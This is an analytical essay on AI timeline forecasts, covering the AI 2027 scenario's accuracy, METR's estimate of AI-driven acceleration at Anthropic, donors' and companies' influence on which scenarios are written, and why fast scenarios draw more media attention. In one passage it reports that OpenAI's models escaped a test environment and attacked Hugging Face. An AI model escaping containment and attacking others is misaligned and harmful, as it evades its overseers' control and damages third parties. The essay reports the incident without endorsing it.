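*AI 2027* was wrong in the other direction at first, as events moved more slowly than the scenario. Its team put the actual pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's and later at about 75 per cent, which is within the range of 70 to 90 per cent that it gave in August 2026. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. If everything in it took proportionally longer, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029 at 65 per cent of the pace, a delay of about a year and a half, or in late 2028 at 75 per cent, a delay of about a year. Both delays are small compared with the gap between the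 team and the panel.

The panel's errors concern test scores and tasks with clear answers, while the scenario also covers how much AI helps a company and changes the world around it. The truth therefore isn't necessarily somewhere in the middle. If AI improves faster on tests than in ordinary work, a panel can underestimate the scores while a scenario overestimates the consequences. The team also graded its own scenario and had to decide how to combine many different predictions into one figure.

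A mixture of the two explanations could also produce errors in opposite directions. Knowledge could lead the safety community to expect faster progress than most researchers do, and selection could lead it to overestimate that progress.

Revisions offer another clue, because a forecaster with no consistent bias should revise about equally towards earlier and later dates. The AI Impacts survey's forecasts have moved earlier in every round since 2016, by 1 year, then 13, then 5. The *AI 2027* team has moved its dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model, and the team's 2026 updates moved its dates earlier again. This suggests that the wider field had more to learn than the *AI 2027* team. But a single large surprise, such as the success of ChatGPT, can account for most of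 the survey's movement.

### An estimate from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, the *AI 2027* team returned to a forecast close to its original one. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

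Lifland's previous median was around 2030. Even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates on the team, had given such rapid acceleration only about a 4 per cent chance. If selection had simply made the team too optimistic about AI progress, they should mostly have been surprised by how slow it was. In this case, rapid progress surprised people who had access that outsiders lacked.

However, outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted it as proprietary. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which might leave no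 lead over the scenario.

METR's researchers also belong to the community whose beliefs are in question, and Mother Jones describes that community as a small world. A sceptic who spent the same 11 weeks at Anthropic might have reached a different conclusion. Lifland and colleagues relied on the METR report more than on any other source, so their change of view does not independently confirm it.

Some people who take short timelines seriously thought the reaction went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. thezvi also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because the AI companies had already described how fast their work was going. If that is right, METR mostly made existing claims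 more credible to its readers.

The writer Ramez Naam reached a very different view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the tasks AI could handle there were much shorter than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts had predicted. Naam argues that tests favour tasks with clear answers and leave out the messiness of real work.

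Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hadn't released anything as detailed, so he and METR were looking at different companies. They also measured different things, as METR estimated the speed of AI progress and Naam examined the length of tasks that AI can do. Both could be right, and a dispute like this would be much easier to resolve if all three companies published the same measurements.

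### Why accuracy over a year may not carry over

A forecaster who was right about the past year may still be wrong about when AGI arrives. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person 3 hours, and this length doubles every 4 months. After a year it would be 24 hours. If each doubling instead took 10 per cent less time than the one before, it would be about 31 hours. Measurements may be too imprecise to tell these results apart. But AI would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 38 months on the steady trend and after 25 months on the accelerating one. Two forecasters could therefore make equally good predictions for the first year and still disagree by more than a year about this milestone.

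It is also unclear whether 2,000 hours is the right milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. It therefore adds forecasts based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue. These measures may be better, but forecasters still have to choose a threshold and extrapolate to it.

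Superforecasters have a similar problem, since they earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. In the 2022 tournament, they also made forecasts about the growth of computing power for training AI that have already proved wrong.

Counting correct predictions can also exaggerate the evidence. If one advance in training methods improves scores on ten programming tests in the same month, a forecaster who expected the advance will appear to have been right ten times instead of once.

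### Studies that would separate the explanations

AI safety fellowships and AI companies could ask all applicants for a forecast before deciding whom to accept, and again two years later. The initial difference between applicants' forecasts and those of similar graduates who never applied would measure selection. The change among people who were accepted, minus the change among those who were narrowly rejected, would measure the effect of joining.

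Suppose applicants start with an average forecast of 2035 and similar graduates with 2045. Two years later, the applicants who were accepted have moved to 2031 and those who narrowly missed have moved to 2034. Selection then accounts for ten years of the gap and joining for another three. The study would also need to follow people who leave the field, because if those with late forecasts tend to leave, the remaining group's average will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

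People who join a field gain colleagues as well as information, and they may adopt their colleagues' dates without learning anything about AI. To test for this, both communities could answer the same questions about test scores and ordinary work over one, three and five years. If insiders are learning something real, their forecasts should become more accurate after they join, whereas conformity alone should move their dates earlier without improving their accuracy.

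A more direct test would give insiders' information to people who stay outside the community. The next time an AI company admits visiting researchers, a forecasting institute could recruit sceptical forecasters who are willing to go and send a randomly chosen half. Those sent would see the same confidential evidence as the other visitors and publish only their forecasts from before and after the visit. If their dates moved much closer to the insiders' than those of the sceptics who stayed home, that would be strong evidence that knowledge explains the gap. If the two groups still gave similar dates, selection would become the more likely explanation.

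## What funders' priorities do to the scenarios that get written

Several people worked on *AI 2027* for more than a year, and few writers can do that without funding. Donors therefore help decide which forecasts become scenarios, whether those forecasts reflect what the writers know or how the writers were selected. Donors' priorities could change the mix of published futures even if every author honestly reports their view.

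### How money could change a scenario

The simplest possibility is that a funder picks authors who already agree with it. Suppose 40 out of 100 applicants expect AGI within five years and the other 60 expect it later. If the funder accepts half of the first group and a quarter of the second, 20 of the 35 successful applicants, or 57 per cent, will expect AGI within five years, even though nobody has changed their mind. To show that a funder had selected for agreement, a researcher would need the rejected applications, each applicant's forecast from before the decision, and an independent rating of the proposals. The rating is needed because the applicants with short timelines may have written better proposals.

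Authors can also guess what a funder wants and supply it. Someone who privately expects AGI in 2040 might propose a story set in 2029 because they think a worried donor will like it, and the donor may never find out. A gap between the dates authors give in private and those in their proposals would be evidence of this. A funder could also test for it by telling a random half of applicants its view before they write their proposals, then comparing what the two halves propose.

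Finally, a funder can commission a particular scenario, such as one in which AI progress plateaus. This is the easiest kind of influence to prove, because a contract or call for proposals would mention it. But paying someone to estimate when AGI will arrive is different from paying for a scenario in which it arrives in 2028.

A donor has influenced a scenario if it would have been different had somebody else paid for it. Motives alone don't establish this, even though a donor who fears AI has a reason to prefer alarming scenarios and a donor who sells software has other preferences.

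### Who paid for what

AI Futures Project says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. The fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the project, more than for any other organisation. This includes $95,000 already paid and $500,000 that depends on matching donations. The remaining $1.44 million matches the figure in the project's fundraising appeal (AI Futures Project, 2025), which also reports $3.05 million from private donors.

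Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Most of the money has come from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The clearest record for the Centre for Future Generations is its account of how it spent a $30,000 grant for its AI scenarios.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,035,000 | 2025 | General support |
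| AI Futures Project | Private donors | $3.05 million | By September 2025 | No project specified |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million in nine grants | June 2022 to October 2026 | Mostly general support |
| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 in two grants | May and October 2026 | General support |
| Epoch AI | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | January 2025 | General support |
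| Centre for Future Generations | ACX Grants | $30,000 | Awarded in 2025 | Updating and modelling five AI scenarios |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,022,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Modeling Cooperation, a project that Convergence Analysis hosts | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $66,000 | 2025 | General support |

Almost all of this is general support, which recipients can spend as they choose, so the table shows no sign that anyone commissioned a short-branch scenario. The only grant tied to scenarios paid for work on a set that runs from slower progress to an intelligence explosion. The closest thing to a commission is a smaller grant within Epoch's total. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch* lists it as $188,558 for AI-related "worldview investigations", meaning research on the large questions that guide a donor's strategy. Open Philanthropy's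 *Epoch* (2022) had already described forecasting transformative AI as part of Epoch's work. In both cases the donor paid for research on a question.

Epoch depends heavily on this one donor, which accounts for about 96 per cent of the donations whose amounts Epoch lists. The October 2026 grant alone was $22.7 million. Comparing the timing of grants with changes in Epoch's forecasts would require care, because Epoch and its funder sometimes give different dates for the same grant. Epoch dates a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while *Epoch AI* (2025), from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, dates it to February 2025.

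CFG's accounts show how little a scenario can cost. Nearly all of the $30,000 went on 85 per cent of one analyst's salary for four months, equivalent to a full-time salary of about €88,000 a year. A carefully researched long-timeline scenario would therefore be cheap for any of the large donors here. CFG's funding page gives no amounts for its wider income, but it names two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, that cover its basic costs for five years, and programme funders that include an AI safety fund and ARIA, a British government research agency.

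Funding for Convergence Analysis, an institute that studies AI scenarios, is harder to trace. The only related sum on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is for Modeling Cooperation, a separate project. Convergence Analysis held a conference on the economic effects of near-term AI with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute in October 2024, but co-hosting doesn't show who paid for it. The RAND grant supports a whole centre, with no mention of scenarios.

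The table leaves out the British and OECD sets. The Government Office for Science spends public money. The OECD's general budget comes from its member countries, but governments and other donors can also pay for particular projects, so it's unclear who paid for its AI scenarios. In Canada, CIGI thanks officials from Policy Horizons Canada for leading two of the discussion groups in its 2025 exercise. Leading the groups gave these officials a chance to influence the content, regardless of who paid for the event.

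The table also doesn't show that scenarios and the evidence people use to judge them can share a funder. In the 2025 round, Tallinn's fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus and $548,000 for METR as well as the money for the AI Futures Project. The *AI 2027* timelines model extends METR's trend, and critics often compare scenarios with Metaculus forecasts. Sharing a donor makes the three less independent than they look, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

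### Do worried donors reward urgency?

Funders who want to prevent an AI catastrophe want their money to make a difference in time, so they have a reason to prefer projects about near-term dangers. Applicants write as if urgency helps them get funded. In its pitch, CFG promised to build "awareness and urgency" among European policymakers. The AI Futures Project warned that society isn't ready for AGI. When Convergence Analysis launched as a scenario institute, it told readers that timelines had shortened and that society urgently needed clarity.

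Donors are also reorganising around the prospect of advanced AI. EA Funds, which distributes donations on behalf of people in effective altruism, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. It expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and fears there won't be enough organisations to use it. Forecasting is eligible for the new fund, but a writer who thinks AI progress is about to stall might assume from the name that the fund isn't meant for them.

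The way Tallinn's fund chooses grants also gives the charge some support. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn says how much he trusts each evaluator. Software combines the answers, and he can adjust the final amounts. Three quarters of the money for the AI Futures Project came on the recommendation of one group of six evaluators. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and a panel like this is likely to favour applicants who take AI risk seriously.

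But people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about dates. Another group of evaluators, which recommended $361,000 for the project, included Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The fund publishes totals for each group but not for each evaluator, so we can't tell whether evaluators who expect later dates recommended less money.

CFG's grant is a better counterexample. It came from ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs through his blog. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, yet he helped to pay for a set of scenarios that includes a plateau. CFG used the set to test more than 40 policy options and published the 20 that did well in all five scenarios, so the slow futures affected the advice. But the scenarios already existed when CFG applied, so the grant is weak evidence about whether a promise of urgency changes what people write.

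Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who donated to the AI Futures Project, said *AI 2027* was substantially faster than he predicted. He gave a small sum anyway and called it a bet on the team's future judgement. The project also describes donations as a bet on the team rather than on specific activities. Donors who reason this way may still end up funding many short-timeline scenarios, because they are choosing people whose views are already public.

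Most of the money on record arrived after *AI 2027* came out, so it can't explain why that story is set in 2027, but it could affect what the team writes next. In its fundraising appeal, the team gave a 50 to 75 per cent chance that it would prioritise tabletop exercises and a guide for American policymakers. It gave new endings for *AI 2027* a 25 to 50 per cent chance, although it was especially keen to write one with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027. The policy work may have ranked higher because donors preferred it or because the team thought it more useful. A donor who wanted the ending with longer timelines could have got it written by offering to pay for it.

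### The opposite charge against Open Philanthropy

Some people think donors' money pushed the field in the other direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy's timelines were too long, that its estimates of the risk of catastrophe were too low, and that these views controlled its funding. He has an interest in the question because MIRI had sought money from Open Philanthropy. He recalls its staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on roughly these views and that MIRI should address them. This is the most direct testimony on record that a funder's timelines pressured applicants, though it is one person's memory of private conversations.

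His main example is a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. It gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her model, transformative AI arrives in the first year that somebody could afford the computing power needed to train it. She estimated that requirement from several biological comparisons. With the methods of 2020, training would take about 10²⁸ calculations if it resembles the processing a human brain does in a lifetime, and about 10⁴¹ if it resembles all of evolution. She also assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years.

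The result depends heavily on the weight given to each comparison. Reducing the requirement tenfold takes about 3.3 halvings, so an author who starts from a figure ten times lower brings the date forward by about 7 to 12 years if spending on computing stays flat, and by less if it grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each number to what he thought more accurate, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method which can produce either date only reflects people's own intuitions. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, so Open Philanthropy's best-known long forecast helped him arrive at a short one.

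Cotra's date was one of several that people at Open Philanthropy gave publicly. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the organization's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also stated his probabilities.

| Date | Source | View |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | More than a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2036 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Median of about 2050 |
| 2021 | A report based on the history of technology and research | Much later than Cotra's |
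| November 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two thirds by 2100 |
| Early 2023 | Tom Davidson's report on take-off speeds | Much earlier than Cotra's |
| December 2025 | Karnofsky, speaking for himself | More than 50% by about 2031 |

Over four years, Karnofsky's median forecast moved about 30 years earlier. He no longer speaks for Coefficient Giving, so his latest view can't be treated as the organisation's. He accepts that his old timelines may count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, and says Kokotajlo was more accurate in one of their exchanges.

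A former grantee with some inside knowledge agreed that Open Philanthropy's overall view in 2020 was a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. But he and others denied that the median determined the grants. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason for giving the subject such high priority. Between 2016 and 2022 he asked what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. Several staff also thought their money would achieve more if AI arrived soon, so they directed grants towards that possibility. A funder with a 2050 median can therefore spend most of its money on the possibility that AGI arrives by 2036.

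Yudkowsky criticised the 10 per cent figure, comparing Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who calmly announces a 10 per cent chance of sinking by next week while somebody else is trying to get people into the lifeboats. He argued that Open Philanthropy's respectability made such forecasts harmful, even though the organisation also funded safety research. This can be true only if people would have listened to the louder warnings if the calmer ones had not existed, which neither side can show.

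Evidence also conflicts on whether grantees adjusted their views. The former grantee once asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about a research question. The person refused to answer because they didn't want grantees to copy the organisation's beliefs, which he found frustrating. Such a refusal is meant to stop authors from anticipating a funder's wishes, but it doesn't work if the funder has already published its forecasts. He thought people did defer to Open Philanthropy, mostly because of its reputation for good thinking and less because of its money. Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously. They wanted this kept private because they feared drawing people into AI who would ignore the risks. If this account is right, the published forecasts misled outsiders about the range of views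 inside.

The dispute over superforecasters is a better test because it involves numbers. Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters who took money from Open Philanthropy had worked out that it wanted to hear later dates and lower risks. As evidence, he said that its contest for criticisms of its views gave all the prizes to entries that argued in that direction. In 2020 Cotra's model predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Forecasters trying to please the funder by agreeing with it would have predicted much larger sums. Yudkowsky's explanation works only if the funder secretly wanted disagreement in one direction, and a critic could as easily invent a motive for wanting the opposite. He partly conceded the point, accepting that the superforecasters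 may honestly have been worse at predicting AI than Open Philanthropy was.

Open Philanthropy probably did not hold back Davidson's report because its result was awkward, although the timing raises a similar suspicion. The report appeared two months after ChatGPT, when short timelines had become more respectable. But someone who helped build its model said that the basic argument was in place by December 2021 and that the final report was almost ready before ChatGPT came out. The delay came from a year of added features, comments and checks.

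There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's median timeline was long, but not that this estimate determined which research it funded. The defence that it didn't is weaker for public communication, which includes scenarios. The former grantee said he didn't know how willing the organisation had been to fund public communication about short timelines, and he recalled few projects that were ready for funding in 2020. If a team applied then to write something like *AI 2027*, the funding decision would be very informative, and Coefficient Giving could check its files for such applications.

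It is also too early to say whose forecast was more accurate. Yudkowsky gave few explicit forecasts, but one participant inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from Yudkowsky's bets and remarks. They thought his forecast would look better than Cotra's if AI capable of taking over the world and running the economy arrived before 2037, which they gave a 55 per cent chance.

### Commercial interests in fast and slow futures

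AI companies can profit from forecasts of short timelines because investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most work. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that some people had called a recent attack by OpenAI's models on another company, Hugging Face, a marketing stunt. It also reported that the models really had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack, though OpenAI could still benefit from the publicity.

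One critic reads *AI 2027* as close to an OpenAI business plan. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, which the story's OpenBrain resembles. Most of the assumptions the critic finds shaky would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if true. In one ending, the American government shuts down the rival AI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The critic argues that people who have spent years at a company absorb its view of the world, even if they later leave in protest, and doesn't accuse the writers of lying.

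Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, and 40 years of that shift came before he joined OpenAI in 2022. Working there can't explain most of the change, though it may have influenced the plot of AI 2027, with its single leading company and its race against China. The story would also be a poor advertisement for an AI company, since in one ending OpenBrain's AI kills almost everyone.

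*Comments on “AI 2027”* points out that the scenario predicted $140 billion of revenue for OpenAI in 2027, while OpenAI's own forecast at the time was about $125 billion in 2029. A team repeating an investor pitch would probably have used the company's numbers. But a forecast more optimistic than the company's own is unlikely to displease its investors.

Investors' interests depend on what they already own. Someone who expects faster progress than the market does can profit by buying shares and being right, as some of Open Philanthropy's advisers reportedly did. Once they own the shares, they also gain if other people come to expect faster progress, whether or not it happens. Epoch keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares because, it says, this gives it more money in the futures where its work matters most. It has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and investment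 firms. It considers editorial independence, among other things, before accepting such work, and it publishes a list of clients. These disclosures let readers look for bias, but the client list alone is not evidence of it.

Other businesses besides consultancies benefit from continuity. A software company that charges for each employee who uses its products would lose sales if AI did most office work. Insurers, publishers and business schools could also lose a great deal if AI advanced quickly. Their interests get less attention than those of AI companies, perhaps because a report that assumes ordinary change doesn't look like a sales pitch. But the evidence that commercial interests altered particular scenarios is no better for these businesses than for AI companies.

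Some businesses gain from promoting both dramatic and gradual futures. An AI company may want investors to expect AGI soon and regulators to see an ordinary product that needs no special rules. A consultancy may use a frightening scenario to win a client and a gradual one to sell the work that follows. Commercial influence is easier to test for than a donor's because the same firm often describes the future to different audiences. If AI companies give investors earlier dates than they give regulators in the same year, the difference is more likely to reflect commercial interests than what the companies believe.

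## Why fast scenarios get more media attention, and what follows

Donors affect which scenarios get written, but journalists, video makers and people who share links have more influence over which ones reach the public. Most of the evidence on this concerns *AI 2027*, because its authors and promoters published audience figures.

### How *AI 2027* spread

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the weeks after its launch on 3 April 2025, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the same period, 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members also appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

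The largest recorded audience came from a half-hour video about the scenario by 80,000 Hours, which expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. Viewers watched for a total of 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine minutes per view, or 29 per cent of the video.

The film had cinematic lighting, a former actor as presenter and a mention in a newsletter with 500,000 recipients, so its success wasn't all due to the subject. But the same team's next film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, took about as much work, cost slightly more and got 2.7 million views. It had three months less to gather views, but views of both films had fallen off by December. 80,000 Hours is unsure why the second film did less well. It guesses that people were less inclined to share it, that its story trailed off towards the end, and that a new channel's second video is less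 exciting than its first. It thinks the subject was probably a major factor in the success of the *AI 2027* film, because a BBC World Service video about the scenario also did unusually well and one YouTuber's video about it did 8.1 times as well as her average. These examples are suggestive, but nobody would have listed a video about *AI 2027* that flopped. On Chinese platforms, many posts about the scenario got very few views, likes or comments, even though China's internet controls didn't block its website.

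In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice president, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name *AI 2027*, but Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo, and Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, is among those who think he meant it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. One critic concluded that Vance had learned from the scenario to fear losing a race, and that it had failed to make the case for safety. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Vance's answer can't show which view is right, since American officials worried about competition with China long before *AI 2027*.

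### The slower essay that came out twelve days later

The best-known slower account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. The essay therefore predicts that society will change fairly gradually. AI capabilities could keep improving quickly while their effects take decades, as happened with electricity.

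| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 |
| Website visitors | Almost a million within weeks | No published figure |
| Largest recorded video audience | 8.9 million views | No published figure |
| Podcasts | Hard Fork, Lawfare, Dwarkesh Patel, Glenn Beck | Hard Fork, Lawfare, Tim O'Reilly, Carnegie |
| Examples of press coverage | Guardian, Washington Post, New Yorker | New York Times, Economist, New Yorker |
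| Format | Dated story with two endings | Essay setting out a worldview |
| Launch | Large publicity campaign | Academic symposium |
| Authors' earlier fame | Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and break with OpenAI, Alexander's blog | *AI Snake Oil*, a book and newsletter |

*AI as Normal Technology* did very well by academic standards. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call it the most influential thing either of them had done. Within a month, three New York Times opinion pieces discussed it in depth, one co-written by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The Economist also covered it, and a New Yorker article contrasted it with *AI 2027*. The version on their newsletter had 565 likes by April 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, but likes can't be compared with website visits.

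The two accounts seem to get roughly equal attention in serious newspapers and magazines, but *AI 2027* is far ahead in the available figures for mass audiences. Weighting scenarios by attention therefore gives different results depending on whose attention is counted. Someone who follows the debate through the Economist may have met both views, but someone who follows it on YouTube has probably met only one. A minister who reads the opinion pages could therefore have a more balanced picture than many voters.

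The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the speed of the timelines, because much else differs. *AI 2027* had a popular blogger to rewrite its drafts and a lead author whose departure from OpenAI had already been a news story, as Astral Codex Ten recalls. It also had characters and a plot. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately offer no plot. They tell the *AI 2027* team that 2027 will look much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail because they think writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other side's worldview. A film-maker dramatising slow change would have to invent most of the story. A fairer test would give the same writers, budget and publicity to two stories that differ only in when AGI arrives.

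Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, found this strange, since a weak product release is no evidence for an argument about slow deployment. They concluded that some readers had misunderstood them. The surge shows that journalists don't always prefer faster scenarios. They look for one that fits the week's news, and a disappointing model can make a slower scenario more newsworthy.

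### A title with a year in it

Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* contributed to many people focusing on when AGI would arrive, more than the team had anticipated. The team had chosen the name with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". His colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year. He also wanted it to recall *What 2026 Looks Like*, his successful forecast from 2021. He now thinks only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better, and even that option came with a web address that included 2027.

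He gave this account in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where Yudkowsky objected that the title would damage people's credibility once 2027 arrived. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. Another participant, who expected AGI later than 2027, said that the alternatives would have drawn less attention and that the title did more good than harm if readers understood the dangers. Someone else argued that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, so that everyone can see if they are wrong.

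The last argument is a good one, because a date makes a forecast easier to check. But it supports putting a date in the text more than in the title, which has no room for the footnote about the authors' later medians. In April 2025, MIRI predicted a backlash if 2027 passed without AGI, and wished that the scenario had warned of this more visibly. One participant in the title discussion doubted that the exact year mattered much. He thought that if AI looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have saved its reputation.

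Narayanan and Kapoor also gave up some accuracy in their title to make their position clearer. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they added "Normal" to show that they rejected the view of AI as exceptional. Many readers took the word to mean that AI would be dull or predictable, which the essay denies. Both titles exaggerate the difference between the two accounts, but they helped readers remember which side was which.

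The claim that a title without a year would have drawn less attention is plausible but untested. A newsletter could send the same scenario to random groups of readers under the titles "AI 2027", "AI 2035" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", then compare how many opened it and what date each group took from it. 80,000 Hours used YouTube's testing tool to compare titles and thumbnails for its film, so it may already have some relevant data.

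### Bad news, clicks and famous experts

AI Impacts' point that nearer dangers cause more alarm leaves open whether alarm brings readers. The best experimental evidence on that comes from ordinary news. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed thousands of experiments in which Upworthy, an American website, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The data covered about 105,000 versions and 5.7 million clicks, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before the main analysis. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word increased the click rate by 2.3 per cent.

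This is strong evidence that negative words cause clicks, because readers were randomly shown different headlines for the same story. But the effect is small. One more negative word would raise a headline's clicks from 1,000 to 1,023, and at that rate it would take about 48 extra negative words to triple them. The *AI 2027* film had more than three times as many views as the film about Grok, so negative wording can explain very little of the gap.

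Sharing can amplify a small advantage. Suppose each reader of a story brings in 0.9 new readers on average. Each initial reader then leads to a total of 10 readers, counting the first, because 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the rate rises by 2.3 per cent, to about 0.92, the total is 12.6, so the audience grows by about a quarter. The effect is much smaller for a story that few people pass on, because most of its readers come directly from the publisher.

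The result about headlines has limited relevance to long scenarios. The experiments measured clicks, while a long scenario takes an hour or more to read. They compared different wordings for the same event and did not test near dates against distant ones. Sad words raised the click rate, but fearful words slightly lowered it, and the title *AI 2027* contains no negative words. The result applies better to newspaper headlines about the scenario, which often mention the destruction of humanity.

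Pearl, who has written a book of hypothetical scenarios, thinks frightening ideas stick in people's minds. He told his readers not to base decisions on the book, but some still asked him for advice. By contrast, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Both explanations may be right about some readers. But if fear explains why alarming accounts succeed and hope explains why reassuring ones do, critics can explain away any account's success.

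Another mechanism is the media's choice of experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. The experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. They often applied one big idea to everything and expressed little doubt, which suits television. Experts who combined many ideas and qualified their statements forecast better but were harder to quote.

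Tetlock's finding is about individual forecasters, mostly in politics and economics, so it is only a weak reason to distrust a widely read scenario. Kokotajlo became known in AI safety partly for a 2021 forecast that proved accurate. However, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. The most alarming parts of *AI 2027* concern how governments and companies respond to AI, and his record is weaker on social effects of this kind.

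Tetlock's result doesn't favour the slow account either. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply one big idea to many questions, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong. To apply Tetlock's test to scenarios, a researcher would need to score a few dozen of them for accuracy and compare the scores with audience size. Few scenarios have had large audiences, so one or two could determine the result.

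### How newspapers turned a revision into a retreat

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo, a leading AI expert, had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Other outlets followed, including Antena 3 in Romania (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*) and Večernji list in Croatia (*Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva*). They reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

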